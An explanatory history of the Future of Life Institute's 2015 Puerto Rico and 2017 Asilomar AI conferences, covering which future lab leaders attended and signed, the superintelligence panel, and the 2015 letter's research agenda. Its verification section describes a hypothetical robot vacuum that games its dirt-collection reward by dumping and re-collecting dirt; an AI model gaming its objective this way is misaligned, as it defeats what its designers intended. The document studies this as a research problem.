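# Future AI lab leaders at the 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar conferences

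## The organiser, the people and the state of AI in 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, invited AI researchers, company founders and scholars from other fields to two closed conferences on the future of artificial intelligence. The first was in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, and the second was at the Asilomar conference grounds in California in January 2017. Thousands of people have signed the two public documents that came out of the meetings, an open letter on research priorities (the 2015 letter) and a list of 23 one-sentence principles (the Asilomar principles). Several guests at one or both meetings, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, later led companies that build the most capable AI systems.

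Most people who signed the letter or the principles attended neither meeting. FLI's group photographs and their captions account for about 80 people in Puerto Rico and more than 150 at Asilomar, while the letter has 11,251 signatures and the principles have 5,720, according to its website. Signatories signed in their own names, with their employers listed only as a description. Signing was an endorsement, which is a public statement of agreement. A commitment is narrower. It is an undertaking by a named party to do something or refrain from it, so that others can tell whether the party kept it. Paying for a conference or for research is separate from both.

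### The organiser and its precedents

Five people founded FLI in March 2014. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is its president. His co-founders were Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, who earned a doctorate in statistics at Harvard and later worked on AI safety at DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher in developmental psychology. The institute held its first AI conference ten months after it was founded.

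The Future of Life Institute wrote in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) that the conference aimed to identify research directions that could increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. To do this, it wanted the people building AI in universities and companies to talk with experts in economics, law and ethics. The choice of guests fits the aim, since a research agenda has little effect unless researchers take it up.

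Three of those builders, the DeepMind founders Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, helped to convene the meeting. They sat on its eleven-member scientific organising committee with academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and industry researchers such as Peter Norvig of Google. The 2017 committee had seven members, all of whom had served on the first, and included no DeepMind founders.

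FLI kept journalists out of the Puerto Rico meeting and applied the Chatham House Rule, which it took to mean that nobody would share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. Conn (2017) explained in *Beneficial AI 2017* that FLI relied on a "FrieNDA", a pun on "non-disclosure agreement" (NDA), for Asilomar and published videos and slides only where the speaker approved. The public record of both meetings is therefore largely what FLI and the speakers chose to release.

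The meetings had two precedents. In 1975 Paul Berg, Maxine Singer and other biologists held a conference at Asilomar on the possible hazards of recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) and how to regulate work with it. In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell led the panel, and both later joined FLI's organising committees.

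### What AI could do, and what people feared it might become

AI in 2015 was a collection of specialised systems, each built separately, so a program that labelled photographs could not translate a sentence. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the text of the 2015 letter, lists speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering among the field's recent successes. It also describes such techniques moving from the laboratory to the market, where even a small gain in performance could be worth large sums and so attract more investment.

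The Asilomar meeting took place two years later, almost six years before the release of ChatGPT. The biographies in *Participants & Attendees*, a Future of Life Institute booklet for the meeting, suggest what counted as leading work at the time. They mention Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that Amodei had helped to develop, and the sequence-to-sequence model, a method for turning one string of words into another that Ilya Sutskever had developed at Google. DeepMind already described its business as "general-purpose learning algorithms". Safety research had become more concrete since 2015. Amodei and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on practical ways AI systems can go wrong.

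Much of the discussion at both meetings was about systems that did not exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. FLI's programmes often used the looser phrase "human-level AI". Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task.

One proposed route from the first to the second is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each round of progress speeds up the next. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so a system that matched human researchers at it could help build a successor that was even better at it. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit within two years. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rounds get shorter. If each improvement is harder to find than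 the last, and the difficulty grows faster than the systems' skill, progress stays gradual or stalls.

FLI treated the question as open. It titled a session in Puerto Rico "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is the rapid version of this process. A panel at a workshop before the Asilomar conference debated whether the takeoff would be fast or slow, or would happen at all.

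An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover control over their future. A catastrophe that killed a great many people would not count if civilisation later rebuilt itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) use the terms existential risk, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence in the last three principles but do not define them, so two people could sign the same principle with quite different machines in mind.

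### The companies at the time of each meeting

Of the AI companies that the future leaders at these meetings founded, only DeepMind existed in January 2015. Google had bought it in January 2014 (Statt, 2015, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*). Sutskever was also at Google, where he had joined Google Brain, a research team separate from DeepMind, after Google acquired DNNResearch, a start-up he had co-founded. Elon Musk ran SpaceX and Tesla and had no AI laboratory of his own.

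OpenAI began in December 2015, eleven months after Puerto Rico and thirteen months before Asilomar. Altman, Musk and Sutskever were among its founders, and Amodei joined it as a research scientist. The future lab leaders at Puerto Rico had mostly come from one company, Google, but Asilomar brought together the leading figures of two rival laboratories.

The other three companies were founded after both conferences. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk had launched xAI by July 2023, when Fortune (2023) described it as his own AI firm. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic could not have met in Puerto Rico, because neither company existed yet. Neither Altman nor Amodei appears in FLI's photo caption from that meeting.

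### Who attended and who signed

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the evidence does not settle whether the person signed. It does not mean that the person declined.

| Person | Employer, January 2015 | In Puerto Rico | Signed the 2015 letter | Employer, January 2017 | At Asilomar | Signed the Asilomar principles | Latest confirmed post (year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind (Google) | Yes | Yes | DeepMind (Google) | Yes | Yes | CEO, Google DeepMind (2023) |
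| Shane Legg | DeepMind (Google) | Yes | Yes | DeepMind (Google) | Yes | Unconfirmed | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind (2023) |
| Mustafa Suleyman | DeepMind (Google) | Yes | Yes | DeepMind (Google) | Yes | Unconfirmed | CEO, Microsoft AI (2025) |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | Yes | Yes | SpaceX, Tesla; co-founder of OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Founder, xAI (2023) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Google | Yes | Yes, as a Google researcher | OpenAI | Yes | Unconfirmed | Co-founder, Safe Superintelligence (2024) |
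| Sam Altman | Y Combinator | Not in the photo caption | Unconfirmed; not among the prominent signatories | Y Combinator; co-founder of OpenAI | Yes | Unconfirmed | CEO, OpenAI (2025) |
| Dario Amodei | Probably Baidu | Not in the photo caption | Unconfirmed; not among the prominent signatories | OpenAI | Yes | Unconfirmed | CEO, Anthropic (2023) |

FLI's caption to the Puerto Rico group photograph names Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk and Sutskever, which is good evidence that they attended. It does not name Altman or Amodei. They could have attended and missed the photograph, but the conference programme does not list them either.

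Conn named Legg, Suleyman and Amodei in the Asilomar photograph and listed Musk, Altman and Sutskever among the guests "not in photo". Hassabis is on neither list, but he did attend. The programme included a talk and two panels with him, and FLI posted a video of the talk.

Future of Life Institute staff compiled a list of prominent signatories of the 2015 letter, which includes the same five men who were in Puerto Rico. Sutskever is listed as "Google, AI researcher", so he seems to have signed before he left for OpenAI at the end of that year, and his signature is not evidence of any position that OpenAI took. Statt reported on 12 January 2015 that co-founders of DeepMind had signed, so at least some of the DeepMind signatures date from the letter's first days.

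Altman and Amodei are not on the prominent list, but that list holds only about a hundred of the letter's thousands of names. Either could have signed further down, or years later, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) went on collecting signatures. FLI calls a signature "verified" when its staff have been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly confirmed signing. Every other published name has passed an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a review by a member of FLI's vetting team. A well-known name on the open list without the "verified" mark would deserve some caution.

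Two of the seven signatures on the Asilomar principles are confirmed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) names Hassabis and Musk among the signatories. In the same newsletter, FLI claimed endorsements from AI research leaders at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among other companies. Sutskever, who was OpenAI's research director in January 2017, and Legg would both fit that description, but this does not confirm that either of them signed.

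Two entries for January 2015 are based on other evidence. Altman became president of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, in 2014 and still held the post at the time of Asilomar. Amodei's biography in the Asilomar booklet mentions earlier work at Google and at Baidu, the Chinese search company, but gives no dates. Baidu is the more likely employer for January 2015, because Baidu's Deep Speech 2 developers published their results that December.

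The last column gives years because these people change jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning from May 2023, lists its signatories' posts at the time. It lists Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI, which he left in 2024. The entries for Hassabis, Legg and Amodei come from the same list. Those for Altman and Suleyman come from Futurism's *Steves Unite*, an article on a later open letter about superintelligence that neither had signed.

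Jack Clark attended Asilomar as OpenAI's director of strategy and communications and later co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, then an analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, also attended in 2017 and later sat on OpenAI's board. Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, signed the 2015 letter but is not in the Puerto Rico caption.

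### Misleading dates on FLI's website

FLI's website dates these documents months too late. It gives 28 October 2015 for the 2015 letter, 12 October 2015 for the account of the Puerto Rico conference and 11 August 2017 for the Asilomar principles. These appear to be the upload dates of the current pages.

Outside reports show the actual order of events. Statt wrote on Monday 12 January 2015 that FLI had issued the letter on Sunday. That was 11 January, six days after the conference closed. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Madison, Wisconsin, who had been in Puerto Rico and had signed the 2015 letter, later responded to the principles in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017). He called the 23 principles "recently published" on 1 February 2017, half a year before the date on FLI's page.

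The letter came eleven months before the founding of OpenAI. The website's dates would put it only weeks before, which might make the two look like part of the same effort.

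## What the future lab leaders did and said at the meetings

The future lab leaders had different roles at the two FLI conferences. The three DeepMind founders helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting but not Asilomar. Musk spoke in Puerto Rico and sponsored Asilomar. Sutskever attended both meetings but is on neither programme.

| Person | Puerto Rico, January 2015 | Asilomar, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
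| Demis Hassabis | Organising committee; talk on human-level AI | Talk and panel on human-level AI; superintelligence panel |
| Shane Legg | Organising committee; panel on the intelligence explosion | Talk on superintelligence; research-agenda panel |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Organising committee | Panel on AI and work |
| Elon Musk | Talk on the intelligence explosion | Sponsor; superintelligence panel |
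| Ilya Sutskever | Present | Present |
| Sam Altman | Absent from the programme and the photo caption | Panel on AI and law |
| Dario Amodei | Absent from the programme and the photo caption | Short talk and panel at the workshop; research-agenda panel |

FLI introduced its 2015 lists of panellists with the word "include", so the lists may be incomplete, and Suleyman or Sutskever may have joined a panel in Puerto Rico without being listed.

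None of the seven is listed as a funder of the first meeting. The Future of Life Institute said the funding and organisational support came from Tallinn, the institute itself and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre Tallinn had co-founded. For Asilomar, Conn thanked five sponsors: Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project, and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre at MIT. She gave no amounts, so Musk's share of the cost is unknown. His contribution was separate from the $10 million he gave for safety research.

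### The programmes

A typical session in Puerto Rico lasted three hours and had a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel discussion. FLI scheduled an overview and economics for Saturday, advanced AI in two parts for Sunday 4 January, and law and ethics for Monday morning.

Hassabis spoke in the morning session, "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", as did Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. The session covered whether human-level AI would arrive and by what route. The programme included whole brain emulation, or copying the workings of a brain in software, as one possibility. The organisers asked speakers to leave questions about ethics and machines' goals until the afternoon.

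Musk, who had no AI laboratory, spoke in the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Selman, Tallinn and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had published the book *Superintelligence* the year before. The session's questions were what an intelligence explosion would lead to, whether people could contain the resulting system, and whether "friendly AI" was feasible. Musk's topic was therefore the dangers of AI, while the head of DeepMind gave a talk on how to build it. Legg, the only DeepMind founder listed for the afternoon, joined the panel with Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, the novelist Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

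The Asilomar meeting began with a two-day workshop at which researchers with FLI grants presented their work. Amodei gave a short talk there and joined Yudkowsky, Jan Leike of DeepMind and others on a "red-team" panel, whose task was to look for ways AGI could go wrong. The main conference followed from 6 to 8 January. On the first day, Suleyman sat on a panel about how AI was automating and augmenting work.

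Saturday 7 January followed the same order as the Sunday in Puerto Rico, with human-level AI in the morning and superintelligence in the afternoon. This time Hassabis took part in both. He gave a talk in the morning and then joined a panel that included Yann LeCun, the director of AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal. In the afternoon Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn gave talks, followed by two panels. Hassabis and Musk sat on the larger one, about the likely outcomes of human-level AGI. Legg, of DeepMind, and Amodei, of OpenAI, sat on the other, about the technical research agenda and what researchers could do immediately to improve the chances of a good outcome.

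Altman appeared on the programme once, in the Sunday session on law, policy and ethics. He discussed AI and law with Kate Crawford of Microsoft, the legal scholars Matt Scherer and Ryan Calo, and Kent Walker of Google. The session as a whole dealt with how laws and treaties could keep pace with AI.

### Why the record is thin

FLI wanted candid discussion in Puerto Rico, so it used a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The usual rule lets guests repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it, but FLI's version also kept the statements themselves confidential. No journalists attended. Seven people gave talks in the two Sunday sessions, and the published programme has slides from all of them except Hassabis and Musk, who may have withheld permission or spoken without slides.

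More material is available from Asilomar than from Puerto Rico, because FLI filmed the sessions and Conn expected to post almost everything. Her programme links to videos of Hassabis's talk and of the panels with Musk, Amodei and Altman. Legg's talk, the only one listed on superintelligence by a DeepMind founder, has no video or slides, so its content is missing from the published record.

The conference's policy also limited what guests wrote about it afterwards. The blogger Scott Alexander attended and published his impressions the next month in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He explained that the organisers discouraged attributing remarks to speakers, so that people would not worry about how their words might be reported. His post is useful on the mood of the meeting but attributes almost nothing to a named speaker.

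### What the superintelligence panel agreed on

The video of the superintelligence panel drew more attention than any other part of either meeting, and several writers quoted from it. Tegmark moderated, and the nine panellists were Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom, Tallinn, Selman, Russell, the inventor Ray Kurzweil of Google, the philosopher David Chalmers and the author Sam Harris. According to *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE* (Pepping, 2017), they began with quick questions and then discussed timescales, ways of slowing down, risks and benefits.

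Tegmark first asked whether superintelligence was possible. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reported that each panellist said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No". The audience laughed, knowing that he thought superintelligence was both possible and very dangerous. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease* (2017) counted the answers as a unanimous yes, which is fair if Musk's "No" is treated as a joke.

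The panel expressed a little more doubt about whether superintelligence would arrive. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* recorded that Bostrom said "probably", and Harris added that a catastrophe could prevent it. The answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought, because FLI had chosen the panel, which included two of FLI's founders, one of them the moderator, and Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on the danger.

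### Where the panellists differed

The panellists disagreed about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Some expected years, but Musk thought that once an AI was as smart as the most inventive human, it could be "only a matter of days" before it surpassed humanity as a whole. Selman expected AI to pass human ability in some areas well before others. If he is right, there may be no clear starting point for Musk's estimate. Kurzweil, in a remark quoted by Big Think, said that people always stop calling something AI once a machine can do it, so by the time they agree that AGI exists, it will already have been around for a few years.

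Some accounts of the panel confuse this interval with a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* stated that all the panellists thought superintelligence might be years or a decade away. The quotations that the association published do not support this. Musk counted his "days" from the arrival of human-level AI, and he gave no date for that. Harris argued that even a distant date should not reassure anyone, because taking comfort in a gap of 50 or 100 years means assuming that this is long enough to learn how to build the system safely.

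The speakers disagreed more sharply about how to slow down. Bostrom thought the speed of AI progress was very hard to change because strong forces were pushing it. He preferred to make sure the leading developer was far enough ahead to slow down for a few months near the end. A developer six months ahead of its rivals could spend five months on testing and still finish first, but a one-week lead would not leave time for this. The longest quotations come from the association's hand transcription, which has many spelling mistakes and at least one garbled name, so their general sense is more reliable than their exact words.

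Hassabis wanted the most capable developers to agree on safety procedures, and he was open to their jointly deciding to verify their systems, even if this took three years. He called coordination a central problem. In a "harmful race to the finish", he said, developers would cut corners on safety because safety work does not make a system more capable and may hold it back. He expected coordination to be hardest between national governments. This was the most informative remark from a future lab leader on the panel, because Hassabis ran one of the laboratories that such a race would involve. However, he was speaking generally about what would be good and did not commit DeepMind to waiting for anyone.

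Bostrom's proposal works only if one developer is well ahead. Hassabis's proposal can work among developers at a similar level, but each must be able to check that the others have stopped. It also depends on the relevant developers taking part. Alexander noted that the guests at Asilomar were mostly American and European and realised they lacked similar contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

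Musk also worried that a small group with control of AI could become dictators. He wanted to spread access so widely that anyone who wanted AI's powers could have them, and he quoted Lord Acton on the danger of concentrated power. This is hard to combine with Bostrom's approach, because the leading developer has less room for caution when more developers have similar systems. Bostrom had discussed the role of openness in his talk earlier that day, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson asked from the audience whether AI tended towards winner-take-all outcomes, in which whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. If it does, wide access at the start would not guarantee an even distribution of power later.

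Musk's second condition for a good future was a faster link between brains and computers. He argued that people with smartphones are already cyborgs of a kind, but can send information to their machines only slowly, with their fingers. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, his own company for building such a link, which had $100 million behind it, according to Metz.

The transcription ends with an unattributed remark in favour of regulation. The speaker said he disliked regulators and dealt with those for cars and aircraft all the time, but that AI was a public risk like cars, aircraft, drugs and food. He was almost certainly Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Musk was still warning about AI that July, calling it the "greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). Kurzweil also thought technology alone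 would not be enough, since a totalitarian government could misuse even a perfectly safe AI. The association saw a majority in favour of international governance and regulation, but it quoted only a few of the nine panellists, and they were not all proposing the same thing.

Hassabis and Musk disagreed more than it appeared on the panel. In 2018 Hassabis told Metz that he considered both Musk's views and those of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, extreme. Zuckerberg had called Musk's warnings "pretty irresponsible". Hassabis thought that the threat had not arrived and that researchers should use the quiet period to prepare.

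### The later OpenAI directors at Asilomar

Five other guests at Asilomar later became directors of OpenAI: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Shivon Zilis, Reid Hoffman and Holden Karnofsky. Conn names each of them in either her photo caption or her list of guests missing from the photograph. Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was the only one of the five on the main programme. He discussed the economic effects of AI with Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, and two economists.

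Their presence shows that the people who later oversaw OpenAI came partly from the same circle as FLI's guests, but not that they met OpenAI's founders at Asilomar or that anyone there discussed a board seat. Some of the connections predated the conference or were independent of it. Hoffman had been an executive and founding board member at PayPal, which Musk had helped to found. Karnofsky was executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, which employed Toner and helped sponsor the meeting.

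Some overlap between the guests and the later directors was also likely even without the conference. Many guests came from the few organisations that then worked on AI safety or funded it, so a company looking for directors who knew the subject would have considered several of them anyway. Evidence that the conference had an effect would have to come from the people involved, such as a director who said the appointment began with the meeting. Attendance is also weak evidence of what these five believed in January 2017, since FLI had invited sceptics too.

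### Whether the meetings made AI risk a respectable subject

According to SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, the main purpose of the Puerto Rico meeting was to make AI safety more mainstream. The guide quotes Tegmark as wanting to move the conversation "from worrying to working", by which he meant a shift from arguing about how worried to be to doing research that could start at once.

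Alexander thought that Asilomar had succeeded at this. He called it in part a "coming-out party for AI safety research" and described two ways it worked. One was by giving guests cover, since they could tell their colleagues that they were going to hear about unemployment, autonomous weapons and biased algorithms, and that they had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be there. He was exaggerating for comic effect, but superintelligence did take up only one afternoon of the two-and-a-half-day conference.

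The other was common knowledge, which exists when everybody knows something and also knows that everybody else knows it. A speaker told the guests about a postdoctoral researcher who had worked on AI safety in secret so that his professor would not find out, while the professor was doing the same. Both already thought the subject mattered, but each needed to know that the other would not think less of him for working on it. When well-known researchers call for an end to the taboo in front of their peers and the audience applauds, everyone in the room learns at once that their colleagues will not think less of them for such work. The presence of the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI could have a similar effect, even if they said little.

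Alexander acknowledged that the same process can produce an appearance of agreement where there is none. He wrote that the conference created common knowledge of agreement "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was also a sympathetic guest writing about a single meeting.

Other evidence suggests that the subject's standing did rise in these years. Soon after Puerto Rico, the Future of Humanity Institute welcomed the greater "attention and acceptance in the AI community" for the kind of research it had long promoted. By January 2017, three of the guests from DeepMind at Asilomar, Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Pedro Ortega, were research scientists in AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s booklet of biographies. All 37 research teams funded by FLI's first grants presented their work at the workshop. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum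 that the presentations were full of equations, and repeated the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's remark that a field has succeeded when its talks start to get boring.

Much of this has another explanation. The 37 teams had grants, and money can draw researchers to a topic whether or not a conference has made it respectable. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had sent much of its research staff to Puerto Rico, credited Bostrom's book and its own research along with the meeting. In 2018, Allan Dafoe, who worked at the same institute and had been at Asilomar, told Metz that people could now discuss the risks of AI without seeming lost in science fiction, but he does not credit the conferences for this in Metz's article.

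Some guests left Asilomar unconvinced, including Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who had sat on a panel there with Hassabis. At an Amazon conference in March 2018, he took the microphone after a debate on AI risk and argued that existing systems were too limited to justify so much worry about superintelligence. He said that among AI scientists, the idea that people should start worrying was "very much a fringe argument". He and Dafoe could both have been right, because Dafoe was talking about what people could discuss without embarrassment, not what AI scientists believed.

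Events before the Puerto Rico conference could also explain the change. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, five months before the conference. Metz reported that on 19 November, over dinner at Zuckerberg's house, LeCun and others from Facebook tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. The argument had therefore reached the heads of large technology companies before FLI held its first conference. The book may also have helped draw people to the conference, which would make the meeting partly a result of the new interest in AI risk.

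DeepMind's program for the board game Go, AlphaGo, came between the two meetings. In January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion five games to none, and a few months later it defeated Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. Leading researchers had expected this to take another ten years, and LeCun had called such a program unlikely two weeks before the announcement. The surprise gave researchers a reason, unrelated to FLI, to take more capable AI seriously. AlphaGo may explain part of the difference between the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings, but it cannot explain why so many prominent people came to Puerto Rico in 2015.

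Progress in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had a more gradual effect throughout the period. It produced the advances in speech and image recognition that the 2015 letter mentioned, and it brought investment and public attention to the field. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) described a "backdrop of growing interest" in AI from wider society at the time of the second conference.

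The order of events makes it unlikely that the conferences started the change. The book and AlphaGo gave people reasons to think that advanced AI was possible and perhaps dangerous. The meetings could have helped researchers discover that their colleagues also took the question seriously. Alexander's story of the postdoc and his professor shows why that could matter, but one anecdote does not show how many researchers had been hiding such an interest.

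## What the 2015 letter asked for

The 2015 letter has four paragraphs and makes one recommendation, to expand research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Russell drafted it and was the first to sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). FLI attached a much longer paper, the research priorities document, in which Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute gave examples of such research. Only the longer paper discusses superintelligence.

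### Release and signatures

*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website on 11 January 2015. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories that day. A week later, *Artificial intelligence research call*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reported more than 4,000, which is more than a third of the present total. AI Magazine, the AAAI's journal, reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue, and its editor put the number at nearly 7,000 by press time. A sentence on FLI's page still gives the total as "over 8,000", well below the figure on the page's counter.

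The Independent article *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* (Griffin, 2015) reported that anyone could sign the letter. The editor of AI Magazine found students, filmmakers and health-care professionals among the signatories. The number of signatures is therefore a better measure of public interest than of opinion among AI researchers.

Someone probably sorted at least part of the list of signatories in the magazine version, because it begins with AI researchers, continues with entrepreneurs and investors, and then turns to academics in other fields. The editor, however, wrote that the early names appear in the order people signed, and Quanta Magazine likewise called Musk the 37th signatory. The magazine's online record credits the Future of Life Institute letter to ten authors, including Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman. These are the first ten names on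 the list, so the record is not evidence that the DeepMind founders wrote any of the text.

### The argument of the letter

The argument has six steps:

1. AI research is progressing steadily.
2. Its effects on society are therefore likely to grow.
3. The benefits could be very large.
4. There are also potential pitfalls.
5. Researchers can start useful work on avoiding them now.
6. Research on making AI robust and beneficial should therefore expand.

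The signatories cited the field's recent successes and their commercial value in support of the first two steps. AI researchers had come to share methods from statistics and probability, and had more data and processing power. The third step is more speculative. Human intelligence produced everything in civilisation, so tools that magnify it could achieve a great deal. The signatories thought nobody could predict how much, but they called an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable".

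The fourth step has almost no support in the letter. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" without giving an example or estimating how likely or bad they might be. This made it easy to sign, because a researcher who worried about unfair lending software and one who worried about human extinction could both agree that AI had pitfalls.

For the fifth step, the signatories relied on the examples in the attached document. They said the work was needed because AI research had concentrated on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning they work equally well for good and bad goals. A planning program, for example, finds the best way to reach a target whether or not the target is worth reaching.

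The recommendation has no budget, deadline or organisation to carry it out. Its firmest wording, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", describes the aim of the research, not a condition for building or selling a system. It also does not specify whose wishes count. Russell told Quanta Magazine that differences in human values were an "intrinsic problem". He said machines could err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, though he thought that might be difficult.

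The 2015 letter did not propose a pause, a regulation or any other limit on building AI, and it did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Later statements went much further. The Center for AI Safety named extinction in its 2023 statement. Russell also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and a scientific consensus that it would be safe.

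### How the authors drafted the research priorities document

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had major help with the first version from Janos Kramar, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Richard Mallah, who worked on AI at the company Cambridge Semantics. Guests at the Puerto Rico conference also contributed. The three thanked Hassabis and 17 other people by name for "valuable feedback" in the version that FLI cites as the published one. Hassabis is the only future lab leader on that list.

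"Feedback" could include substantial contributions. The acknowledgements also list the law professor Ryan Calo, whom the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) credited with "substantial input". But the acknowledgements do not show which passages Hassabis commented on or whether he agreed with the result.

The authors kept revising the text after January. In the letter's first week, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described a 12-page document, and the Oxford Martin School dated its copy of the Future of Life Institute paper 23 January 2015. The version published in AI Magazine in December mentions over 8,000 signatures, so it cannot be identical to the one the first 70 signatories saw.

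The first part of the document covers problems the authors expected soon, and much of it has little to do with computer science. They wanted economists to study which jobs AI would automate first and what would happen to wages, and lawyers to study liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, the makers might be sued over the 20,000 remaining deaths rather than thanked for the 20,000 lives saved, because the families of those who died would know whom to sue, while nobody could identify the people who were saved.

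In this part, the authors treated regulation as a subject for research. They asked which policies were worth studying and how to judge them, for instance by whether governments could enforce them. They also asked whether it would be practical to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a human deciding each attack, but they did not recommend a ban.

### Verification, validity, security and control

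The authors divided the technical research into four areas, according to how a system can fail. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, which they summarized as "Did I build the system right?" Programmers had already verified some ordinary software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, whose mathematical proof gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Verifying AI is harder because a robot works in surroundings its designers only partly know, and a learning system changes with experience.

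A proof of this kind has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A car might provably keep a safe distance (ψ) as long as its sensors work and the road is dry (φ), but the proof would guarantee nothing on an icy road.

Validity concerns the question "Did I build the right system?", since a system can meet its requirements and still behave in ways people don't want. The paper uses an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own dirt container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again.

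Suppose a room contains 100 grams of dirt, and a robot scores one point for each gram it collects. It scores 100 for cleaning the room once and 5,000 for collecting the same dirt 50 times, though the floor ends up no cleaner. The robot is meeting its requirement exactly as written, but the designers should have rewarded a clean floor instead of the amount of dirt collected. Verification cannot catch this mistake because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

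Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating a system. A well-designed vacuum cleaner is still dangerous if a stranger can take it over. Verification helps because software with fewer bugs gives attackers fewer ways in, but a proof about the software holds only if its assumptions are true.

Control means that people can still direct or correct a system once it is running. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" phrases the problem as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" One of its examples is the moment when an automated car hands control back to a human.

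### The long-term research

The second part of the document applies the same four headings to systems that could learn as broadly as people and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. The vacuum cleaner's problem is much more serious for such a system. The proposed solution, called value alignment, is to give the system goals that match human values and preferences.

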